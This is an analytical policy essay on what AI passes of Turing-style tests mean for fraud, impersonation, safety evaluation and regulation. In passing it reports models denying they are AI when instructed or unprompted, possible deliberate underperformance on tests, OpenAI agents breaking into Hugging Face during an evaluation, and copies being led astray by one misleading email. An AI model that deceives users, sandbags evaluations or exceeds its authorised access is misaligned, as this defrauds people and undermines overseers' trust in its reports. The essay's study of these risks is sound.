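In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (*2025 IC3 Report*, 2026). The table compares losses in these complaints with all reported losses for four kinds of fraud.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
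| Fake jobs and applicants | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and false friendship | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Business email | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |

The true shares are probably higher, because the FBI notes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the AI-related losses also include those from frauds that used cloned voices or fake videos of celebrities, so chatbots that passed as human can't have caused all of them.

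Scammers' own accounts suggest that most use AI as a writing aid. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. They used it to translate messages, improve the tone and draft replies, which a person then pasted into the chat.

About 87% of the staff in one operation did the early, text-based work of finding victims and winning their trust, so there is plenty to automate. Nobody described an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage, and insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. The operations also gave the final stage, in which the victim pays, to their most skilled people. Some criminals have automated more. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in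 extortion, fraud schemes* mentions a bot, sold on Telegram, that manipulates romance-scam victims in several languages.

The early messages in these scams are hard to block because they look harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial safety filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues, and none correctly identified a single one. The filters raised only a few alarms, all over innocent remarks. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had caught 98% of tax scams.

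### Imitating a particular person

A criminal may gain more by posing as the victim's friend than as a stranger. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitation of their lead author by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, software also searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his chats and added the most relevant passages. Each reply cost about four cents.

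The judges were 20 of the author's friends and colleagues, who had known him for between two and 13 years. They didn't know that an AI was taking part. In ten rounds, the AI competed against another friend pretending to be the author, and judges picked the AI seven times, which could easily be luck. The AI won seven of 20 rounds against the author himself, so its true win rate against him could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

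When asked afterwards, six of the 20 said they had suspected that a player might be an AI. The imitation tended to exaggerate the author's habits, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting. It also didn't push back when a friend called it incompetent, though the author would have.

The study's rules made the impostor harder to spot. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and couldn't ask personal questions that would have exposed the impostor. A suspicious relative can ask what happened at last year's birthday party. But an unsuspecting relative won't ask, whereas the judges in this study were trying to spot an impostor.

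Chat was a weak check on identity even without AI. In an earlier round of 30 games among groups of friends, one person imitated another, and judges identified the real person in only 17. A thief who breaks into a messaging account gets much of the material this system used, though not the autobiography or the personality test. Wellyanto and colleagues cite research in which such imitations fail with acquaintances but do far better with strangers, so a new colleague or a bank clerk may be an easier target than an old friend.

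### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had defended Turing's test for decades, came to think that machines able to pass as people were dangerous in themselves. His 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, calls such machines "counterfeit people" and compares them to counterfeit money.

Dennett argued that people will trust one another less once anyone they meet online might be counterfeit, even if reliable ways of exposing counterfeits exist. He also argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of citizens, and that whoever controls enough counterfeit people can use them to exploit citizens' fears and direct their attention. He further warned that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear weapons, can reproduce, so their makers may lose control of them. He wanted to outlaw making them and passing them on, and he proposed a digital watermark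 like the pattern that stops copiers from reproducing banknotes, with severe penalties for removing it.

One reader objected that Dennett's own philosophy gave him little basis for this. He had long held that a system has beliefs if treating it as though it had them helps to predict its behaviour, which may well be true of a chatbot. Others replied that having beliefs isn't the same as being a person, and that a law against impersonation needn't settle whether a machine has beliefs. The replies are right, because a machine's impersonation of a person is no less harmful if the machine has beliefs.

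The San Diego passes support Dennett's starting point, that machines can now pass as people in some settings. Cameron Jones similarly says in the UC San Diego release that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. The later steps in Dennett's argument need other evidence, because a conversational test doesn't show how far trust has fallen, whether bots have changed an election, or whether a program can copy itself rather than just be easily copied by people.

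### From five minutes to a long fraud

A machine that passes a five-minute test can probably get through the opening of a fraud. The rest is much harder to predict, because a month-long fraud also requires the machine to remember what it said, revive a flagging conversation and respond when the victim hesitates to pay.

Suppose one machine running a fraud has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that ends it, and another has a 5% chance. The first will last 30 days 74% of the time and the second 21%. A five-minute test would hardly distinguish them. But a criminal who starts 1,000 conversations would still have about 740 victims after 30 days with the first machine and 215 with the second, so even the worse one could be profitable.

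A real fraud is easier than the test in some ways, because the victim has no human witness for comparison and the criminal can drop anyone who seems sceptical. Scammers can also deal with some obvious checks. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. A five-minute pass is therefore moderate evidence that a machine would be useful to fraudsters, but weak evidence that it could carry out a long fraud by itself. Researchers could find out more by repeating the WhatsApp experiment over several months, with more people and practised human partners.

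### Dangers that need no disguise

A program can pass a Turing-style test and be almost harmless. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, passed in 2014 under a rule that required fooling 30% of the judges, but it could do little beyond deflecting questions. Anyone worried about cyberattacks or weapons would have learnt nothing from that pass.

A system can also be very dangerous when everyone knows it is a machine. A criminal who asks an AI model to break into a company's network doesn't need it to pass as human. According to the Daily Sabah report, a manager at Anthropic said in 2025 that AI now let one person carry out extortion attacks that used to take a team of experts. Likewise, someone who wants help making a pathogen asks a model because it may know more than the people they could otherwise ask.

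Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas, including scams, cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that some people sought help with software for conventional weapons. Passing as human matters for scams and influence campaigns, but hardly at all for the rest.

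A system can also cause harm by going beyond what anyone asked of it. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. A judge who had chatted with the same models for two hours would have had little chance of predicting the break-in, because a conversation doesn't give a model any systems to break into.

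An expert judge can test some of the knowledge behind these dangers, for instance by asking how a certain kind of attack works. But a machine prompted to play an ordinary person should claim not to know, which hides the abilities that a safety test needs to find.

### Skill at deception and the tendency to deceive

A pass shows what a system can do when told to, but not what it tends to do otherwise. In the San Diego experiments, the researchers instructed the models to convince the judge that they were human, and the models complied. Similarly, keeping up a false identity for a year shows that an undercover police officer is very good at lying, not that the officer particularly wants to lie.

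If two models imitate people and follow instructions equally well, they will pass at about the same rate, even if one never deceives anyone unless told to and the other often deceives people without being told to. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so a pass is almost no evidence about which of the two a developer has built.

Failing the test is not much more informative about danger than passing it. A model that refuses to deny being an AI shows some reluctance to lie, but that reluctance may be easy to override. Gressel and colleagues asked three leading models of 2025 whether they were AIs, using five different wordings 20 times each. When the prompt included a one-sentence instruction not to reveal it, no model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. A model could also hide its skill at deception by failing on purpose, and no judge would know.

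To measure a model's tendency to deceive, a tester has to create a situation where deception would help the model but nobody has asked for it, then count how often the model deceives. Wynne did this in the study mentioned earlier, where seven of eight models claimed to be human without being told to. That result is much better evidence of the tendency than any win rate, though it covers only one kind of lie.

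Skill at deception still matters, because it determines how much damage a tendency to deceive could do. A model that often tries to deceive its users but does it badly will soon be caught. If a model with the same tendency can fool a suspicious expert for two hours, its supervisors can't rely on its own account of what it has done.

### What a hiring pass adds

A stranger in a chat window can only ask for things, while an employee has a login, may be able to make payments, and has colleagues who answer questions without wondering why they're being asked.

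Some criminals already seek jobs for the access they provide. The FBI received 691 AI-related complaints about employment fraud in 2025, some of them about applicants who disguised their voices in online interviews. It says the dollar losses are fairly small because the aim is generally to get into private computer networks. North Korean workers in remote jobs have used their access to steal company data and help other cybercriminals. People were in charge in those cases, but a machine that got hired without a person behind it would have shown that it could get the same access by itself.

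The hiring test described earlier doesn't go that far, because the employer agrees to it and handles the identity checks. But a machine that finishes a month's probation has shown that it can pursue a goal for weeks, use ordinary office software and get help from colleagues. These abilities would also be useful for theft or sabotage.

An employer can also run many copies of a machine once one of them has passed. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing its access during a year. The copy that went through probation would almost certainly have a clean record. But if the company runs 1,000 copies and their behaviour is independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will misuse its access. If the copies share a flaw, one misleading email could lead them all to misuse their access on the same day, which is very unlikely with 1,000 human employees. However, a developer who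 finds the flaw can correct it in every copy at once.

Months of real work can also provide evidence of how the machine tends to behave, which conversation can't. An employer can log every file the machine opens and compare the log with what the task required. A clean log is more reassuring if the machine had real opportunities to misuse its access and no sign that anyone was checking.

### What developers' safety frameworks test

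To decide whether a model is safe to release, AI companies rely mainly on dangerous-capability evaluations, each of which tests one specific ability to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers. They don't use Turing-style tests for this. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the model doesn't have to pretend to be anything. The testers give it suitable tools, and often remove its safeguards, to see the most it can do. The companies publish frameworks listing which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They revise these frameworks often, so the dates below matter.

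The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve AI. A model reaches the "High" level in the first area if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through rules on how people may use its products.

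The deception that a Turing-style test measures is therefore largely outside that framework, mainly because of scale. The framework covers harm on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 were less than $1 billion.

Google DeepMind took a different view in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse the model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The framework also considers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to correct them or shut them down. Passing a Turing-style test with ordinary judges would be relevant to the manipulation threshold, but far from enough to show that a model had reached it, because convincing someone that they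 are talking to a human is much easier than changing how they vote.

One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, closely resembled a hiring test. It called for stronger safeguards once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company was concerned that such a model could greatly speed up AI development, perhaps so much that people couldn't make it safe in time. A work trial in an AI laboratory could provide direct evidence about that danger, and far more than one in an accounts department would.

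Dangerous-capability evaluations and Turing-style tests share one weakness. Both mostly measure what a model can do, so separate tests of behaviour are needed to show whether it would do so unasked. The table rates the evidence each kind of test gives about each danger.

| Danger | Short test, ordinary judges | Expert-judge test | Hiring test with work trial | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
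| Passing as a human stranger | Strong | Strong, even for wary targets | Some, if the machine hides what it is | Only if it covers manipulation |
| Imitating a particular person | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak | Needs a test of its own |
| Carrying out a long fraud | Weak | Moderate | Moderate, from weeks of contact | Only if it covers manipulation |
| Cyberattack | None | Weak, from answers alone | Some, if the job involves security | Strong |
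| Help with weapons | None | Weak, from answers alone | None in most jobs | Strong |
| Speeding up AI development | None | Weak | Strong, if the job is AI research | Strong |
| Misusing an employee's access | None | None | Some, if someone checks the logs | Some, in a simulated workplace |
| Acting outside instructions | None | Very weak | Some, over months of light supervision | Weak without separate tests of behaviour |

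## How policymakers read a pass and how to report one

Ministers and legislators usually learn of a pass from a headline rather than from the paper. Headlines rarely include who the judges were, how long they talked or what prompt the machine was given. Without those details, a reader can take a pass as a sign of enormous danger, as no sign of danger, or even as a sign of safety.

### Eugene Goostman in 2014

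The chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, became famous through a University of Reading press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). The university announced that a program had passed the Turing test "for the very first time", at an event in London on the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. It said the program had convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human, above a pass mark of 30%. One judge was Lord Sharkey, a member of the House of Lords who had campaigned for Turing's posthumous pardon. Kevin Warwick, an organiser, called a machine that people mistake for someone they trust "a wake-up call to cybercrime".

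The 33% included judges who were unsure whether Eugene was human, so it didn't mean what the university said. The organisers' own paper, *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), prints the ten conversations behind the figure. Each judge talked to Eugene and a person at the same time, then marked each as human, machine or unsure. Warwick and Shah counted every judge who didn't mark Eugene as a machine. Six of those ten judges marked it as human and four were unsure, so Eugene convinced only 20% of all the judges that it was human. Warwick and Shah argue that Turing's forecast concerned the chance of a "right identification", which an unsure judge hasn't made. That reading of Turing is defensible, but the public heard that a third of the judges had believed the program was a boy.

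Only two of the 30 judges took Eugene for the human and the person for the machine. Four others marked both as human, an answer the San Diego experiments didn't allow. If the judges who gave both witnesses the same mark had chosen at random, and the rest had picked the witness they rated as more human, Eugene would have won about 22% of its games, compared with ELIZA's 23% in San Diego.

The announcement also depended on a single verdict, because the rule required more than 30% and nine judges out of 30 would have been exactly 30%. With so few judges, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 19% to 51%. Five programs had entered, which gave the organisers five chances of a historic result, and the runner-up, Elbot, scored 27%.

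The human witnesses did little to help the judges tell them from the machines. They were unpaid, the organisers had asked them just to be themselves, and they wrote much less than the machines did. In one game, a man gave his height, weight and age in a few words each, while Eugene refused to give its weight, citing its grandfather's advice about volunteering information. The judge, an expert on robotics, marked both as human.

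Some of the press repeated the university's claim. Computer Weekly's *Turing Test 2014 marks historic milestone in artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that the program had "made history". Criticism followed within days. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) noted the complaint that the boy's age and nationality hid odd replies. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who thought it "a great shame" that the media had reported a pass, because it trivialised Turing's idea. The same article points out that PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with schizophrenia, had fooled 48% of psychiatrists in 1972, which means Eugene was not the first program to pass by the 30% rule.

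The program's creator, Vladimir Veselov, called the result "a remarkable achievement" in the press release. Nine days later, RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014) reported Veselov's view that the program "simply imitates a human" and was no leap forward for AI. The university eventually corrected its release, which had called Eugene a supercomputer, but left the claim about 33% of the judges unchanged.

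### The headlines of 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* announced another "first" pass. The evidence was far better this time, because Jones and Bergen made every judge choose between a person and a machine. But the headlines again left out the conditions, most importantly the persona prompt.

Researchers and their universities can contribute to this. Jones and Bergen's 2025 preprint title, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, sounds unconditional, although the abstract mentions the persona. Popular Science's headline, *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, followed that title. The version published in 2026 has a more exact title that specifies "a standard three-party Turing test".

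The UC San Diego press release was more careful than most of the headlines, and one section explains how much the prompts mattered. But the release mistakenly counts ELIZA among "four LLMs" (large language models), and Neuroscience News repeated the phrase. Journalists who copy a release that closely are unlikely to add a condition that the press office left out.

The BGR headline *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* is true of GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, and the people it played against won the other 27%. Without the prompt, the people won 64%. The article mentions "certain conditions" in its second paragraph, but many readers will have seen only the headline.

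*AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) begins by quoting a newspaper's explanation that the test determines whether a machine can "show the same intelligence as a human being". Further down, it gives Jones and Bergen's conclusion that newer models can imitate people in short interactions, and Jones's warning that the models seem to be very good at lying. An official who stops after the first paragraph will come away thinking that machines are now as intelligent as people, which Jones and Bergen didn't claim.

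Headlines sometimes give the wrong explanation for a result. The judges in Agarwal's article were also chatbots, so the result may owe more to how readily AI judges answer "human" than to the tested chatbots' skill at passing for people, which is the explanation in the headline.

### A pass as a sign of superintelligence

Policymakers have cited the test when arguing that AI is becoming dangerous. In July 2023, Lord Ravensdale, an engineer and independent member of the UK House of Lords, opened a debate on advanced AI. He began with language models "likely to be able to pass the famous Turing test" and turned in the next sentence to existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future (Hansard, 2023). He later compared the possible arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every area, to the appearance of Cortés's ships off the Aztec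 coast.

Lord Ravensdale cited the test to show how fast AI was advancing, and concluded that Britain needed new regulation and a public research organisation to develop it. He didn't say that a pass would prove superintelligence was near, but a listener could easily infer it from his remarks.

A pass can't support a claim of superintelligence because the test can't measure abilities above the human level. Even the *Nature* comment arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence treats a pass as its lowest level of evidence. Superintelligence may still be near, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as what AI systems achieve in mathematics or how much AI research they can do by themselves.

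### A pass as a trick

Other commentators think a pass means almost nothing. Marcus subtitled his response to the San Diego preprint "Don't panic" and compared the excitement with that of 2014, when he wrote that Goostman's victory showed how easily people are fooled, not "the advent of SkyNet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who pointed out that the new study's details were less impressive than its title.

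Marcus is right that fooling untrained people for a few minutes is weak evidence of reasoning. But for a government, how easily people are fooled is part of the problem. A fraud can succeed whether the victim trusts the machine because it is intelligent or because it uses slang. In the WhatsApp experiment described earlier, 46% of participants installed an app because an AI they took for a friend asked them to.

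The comparison with 2014 can also mislead. An official who remembers Goostman as a false alarm might dismiss the later passes for the same reason and overlook how much more capable the systems had become. The publicity was similar, but Goostman could do little except deflect questions, while GPT-4.5, which played a bored teenager, could also write software and explain chemistry. Marcus accepts that the newer systems are better.

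### A pass as reassurance

Some people worry that a pass could reassure policymakers. There appears to be no documented case of this in the debates of the US Congress or the House of Lords, or in news reports, although a debate in the European Union or the United Nations might contain one. Lord Ravensdale treated the test as a reason to act. Taking reassurance from a pass is still a mistake worth guarding against, because several ordinary ways of thinking lead to it.

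Passing a Turing-style test does not certify that a machine is safe, though policymakers may hear "passed" that way. Buyers are right to feel safer in a car that has passed a crash test, because it protected the dummy inside. But a machine passes a Turing-style test by deceiving the judge, and a model that insists on telling people it is an AI fails. If a pass is evidence about safety at all, it is mildly bad news, because it shows that the machine could be useful to fraudsters. An official statement can avoid the confusion by leaving out the word "passed" and reporting that judges took the machine for the human in 73% of games.

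A persona prompt that makes a model talk like a shy 19-year-old doesn't remove its other abilities or give it a conscience. The model may still seem familiar, and therefore safe, because people know roughly what a shy 19-year-old can do and what would trouble such a person's conscience. In Parliament, humanlike behaviour has caused alarm instead. Parallel Parliament's *1 Lord Carter of Haslemere debates involving the Cabinet Office* includes a speech about the danger of AI companions that "appear friendly, even caring", and about children who became depressed or killed themselves after growing attached to one. The speaker accuses the makers of designing these chatbots to pass for real people.

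The most persuasive argument for reassurance is that AI reached the milestone and life went on. In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI wrote that "the popular conception of the Turing test went whooshing by". People had talked about the milestone for decades, but according to OpenAI it brought some great new products and "not much about the world changed". The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the same phrase about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports that he suggested people agree that AGI had gone by too and "didn't change the world that much", at least so far.

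OpenAI takes warnings about the next milestone seriously in its statement. The company says that most people still think of AI as chatbots and better search, and that the gap between how they use it and what it can do is "immense". It calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and says that nobody should deploy such a system without being able to control it. It also asks whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself.

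The calm after the passes is weak evidence about those later risks. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming decades at 30%. If a catastrophe is coming, the chance of a calm year or two after chatbots learn to pass as human might still be 95%, because the danger would come from more capable systems. If no catastrophe is coming, the chance of calm might be 98%. Seeing the calm then lowers the official's estimate only from 30% to 29%. It should be much stronger evidence against the prediction that the pass itself would cause upheaval.

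OpenAI also stood to benefit from the more reassuring part of its statement. The statement proposes minimal additional regulation for AI at around the level of late 2025, and says heavier government involvement may be needed only if superintelligence arrives quickly. That position is coherent, but a policymaker who quotes the sentence about the Turing test should also quote the warnings.

### When publicity makes AI seem too dangerous

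Several critics have the opposite concern, that hype makes governments overestimate AI. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, observed that talk of superintelligence had spread from Silicon Valley to the British prime minister, US congressional hearings and the UN Security Council. He feared that it would distract from problems such as discrimination and privacy invasions, justify costly measures such as licences for training AI models, and move decisions into security forums that exclude civil society. His best example is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available and so required little of the products already on sale.

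In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) explains how people can come to treat an impressive performance as evidence of intelligence. A model that writes good sentences is an engineering success, but it doesn't confirm any theory about how the model works, just as a bridge that bears a load doesn't show that it understands gravity. He also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI.

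O'Shaughnessy doubted that the rapid progress of 2023 would continue, and he credited supposed AI discoveries to the scientists who had framed the problems. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which weakens this part of the case. His point about limited political attention and Salvaggio's about inferring too much from fluent writing still hold, because neither depends on how close superintelligence is.

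Ng reports that hype about AGI has misled teenagers choosing what to study and executives choosing what to invest in. He would welcome a public competition in which every AI system failed at several days of remote work, because this would lower expectations and reduce the risk of an investment bubble. But a failure can mislead as much as a pass. A headline announcing that every AI had failed would reassure people far more than any pass has, even though a system that can't yet run a call centre may still be able to break into computers.

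### Third Way's narrow lesson

Third Way, a centre-left US think tank, published one of the few policy papers devoted to the San Diego result. In *AI Passed the Turing Test. What Does That Mean?*, Sexton (2025) says that the test doesn't measure progress towards AGI or superintelligence. He argues that regulators should now give attention to humanlike AI as a separate category, because people may believe that a chatbot is human, or know that it is a machine and still believe that it is conscious. He calls the second possibility the Garland test, after the director of the film *Ex Machina*.

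Sexton is right to distinguish becoming attached to a chatbot from mistaking it for a human, because his most serious examples are mainly about attachment. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself after becoming infatuated with a chatbot. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had survived a stroke, died on his way to meet a chatbot at an address it had invented. A Turing-style test measures whether people mistake a machine for a human, not how attached they become over several months, so it can't show how common such cases will be.

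Sexton proposes age ratings for chatbots, like those for video games, and includes a sample scheme drawn up with the help of ChatGPT. The scheme scores a chatbot from 0 to 3 in ten areas, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. A chatbot with a total of up to 4 is rated "Everyone", and one with 9 to 12 is rated "Teen".

The sample shows how a single total can misrepresent safety. Offering methods of suicide scores 3 with a weight of 3, so a chatbot with no other fault would get 9 points and be rated suitable for 13-year-olds. Claiming to be sentient, or telling a child to keep secrets from adults, scores 3 with a weight of only 1, so a chatbot with only one of these faults would be rated suitable for everyone. Sexton says experts would have to revise the scheme. They would need to add faults that disqualify a chatbot from any rating.

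### Laws that require disclosure

The evidence best supports rules that require a machine, or the company running it, to disclose that the machine is an AI. The San Diego judges often couldn't tell a machine from a person even when trying, so it makes little sense to leave detection to the public.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious | Applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024 |
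| California's bot law | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote | In force since July 2019 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Operators must give clear notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, and must regularly remind users they know to be children | In force since January 2026 |
| GUARD Act, a US federal bill | Chatbots must clearly identify themselves as not human, and companies may not offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18 | Approved by a Senate committee |

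Going by these dates, the EU duty and both Californian laws apply in December 2026. The EU has been revising parts of the AI Act's timetable, so a company relying on a particular date should check the current text. When Fox News published *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*, the GUARD Act had cleared its committee 22–0 but still needed a full Senate vote.

These laws vary widely in scope. California's bot law would probably not have covered most of the comments in the Reddit experiment, even if the readers had been Californian, because the undisclosed AI accounts weren't selling anything or seeking votes. The EU duty applies whatever the purpose of the deception, but it falls on the system's provider, who may not know how a customer uses it.

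Disclosure laws also depend on models and people following them. Researchers have found that a one-sentence instruction usually stops a model from admitting that it is an AI. A criminal can add that sentence and is already breaking more serious laws, so disclosure laws will mainly affect how legitimate companies behave. They may also make people more suspicious of a chat partner who avoids saying whether it is an AI. They do less for someone like Sewell Setzer, because a user can know that a companion is a machine and still depend on it.

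### What governments test

Governments test leading models for things other than whether they pass a Turing-style test, but a minister who hears that a model has "passed" may assume that somebody in government has checked it. The UK government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that its AI Security Institute (AISI) helps it identify emerging risks (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In July, it added that the institute gives ministers the best understanding of what models can do as they advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

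AISI's published work covers models' help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the ability to act without supervision, and how easily users can bypass a model's safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has focused on cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons since the Commerce Department reorganised it in June 2025. Neither institute treats a Turing-style test as a condition for releasing a model. AISI's closest work to such a test is RealityTest, a study of whether models admit to being AI.

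These tests are much more useful than a conversational pass for judging severe dangers, but a good result doesn't prove that a model is safe. The institutes don't publish everything they find, and a model can have abilities that the testers failed to bring out. An official who hears that the government has tested a model could usefully ask which dangers the testers looked for, whether they tested the version now on sale, and what they found.

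### A model briefing

The half-page below is for a minister who has just seen a headline about the San Diego result. It gives the test conditions before the conclusions and describes what the judges did instead of saying that the machine passed. The same headings would work for reporting any other pass.

In the reported pass of the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the judges were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, who weren't selected for knowledge of AI and earned nothing extra for correct answers. They chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, typically with eight messages in each conversation. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 185 of 254 games (73%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The model had been told to play a shy 19-year-old who uses slang, and without that instruction it scored 36%. In a later 15-minute test,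 a newer model, GPT-5, scored 59% with the same instruction. These results show that many people can't tell a suitably prompted AI from a stranger in a short text chat, which criminals and political campaigns can use. That strengthens the case for requiring companies to disclose when a customer is talking to an AI, and for not relying on chat to confirm who somebody is. The results don't show that AI is as intelligent as a person, that it can do a person's job or that superintelligence is near. They also don't show that the model is safe, because the test didn't examine cyberattacks, weapons or how the model behaves without supervision. The next question for policymakers is which dangerous abilities the developer and AISI have tested in the models now on sale, and what they found.
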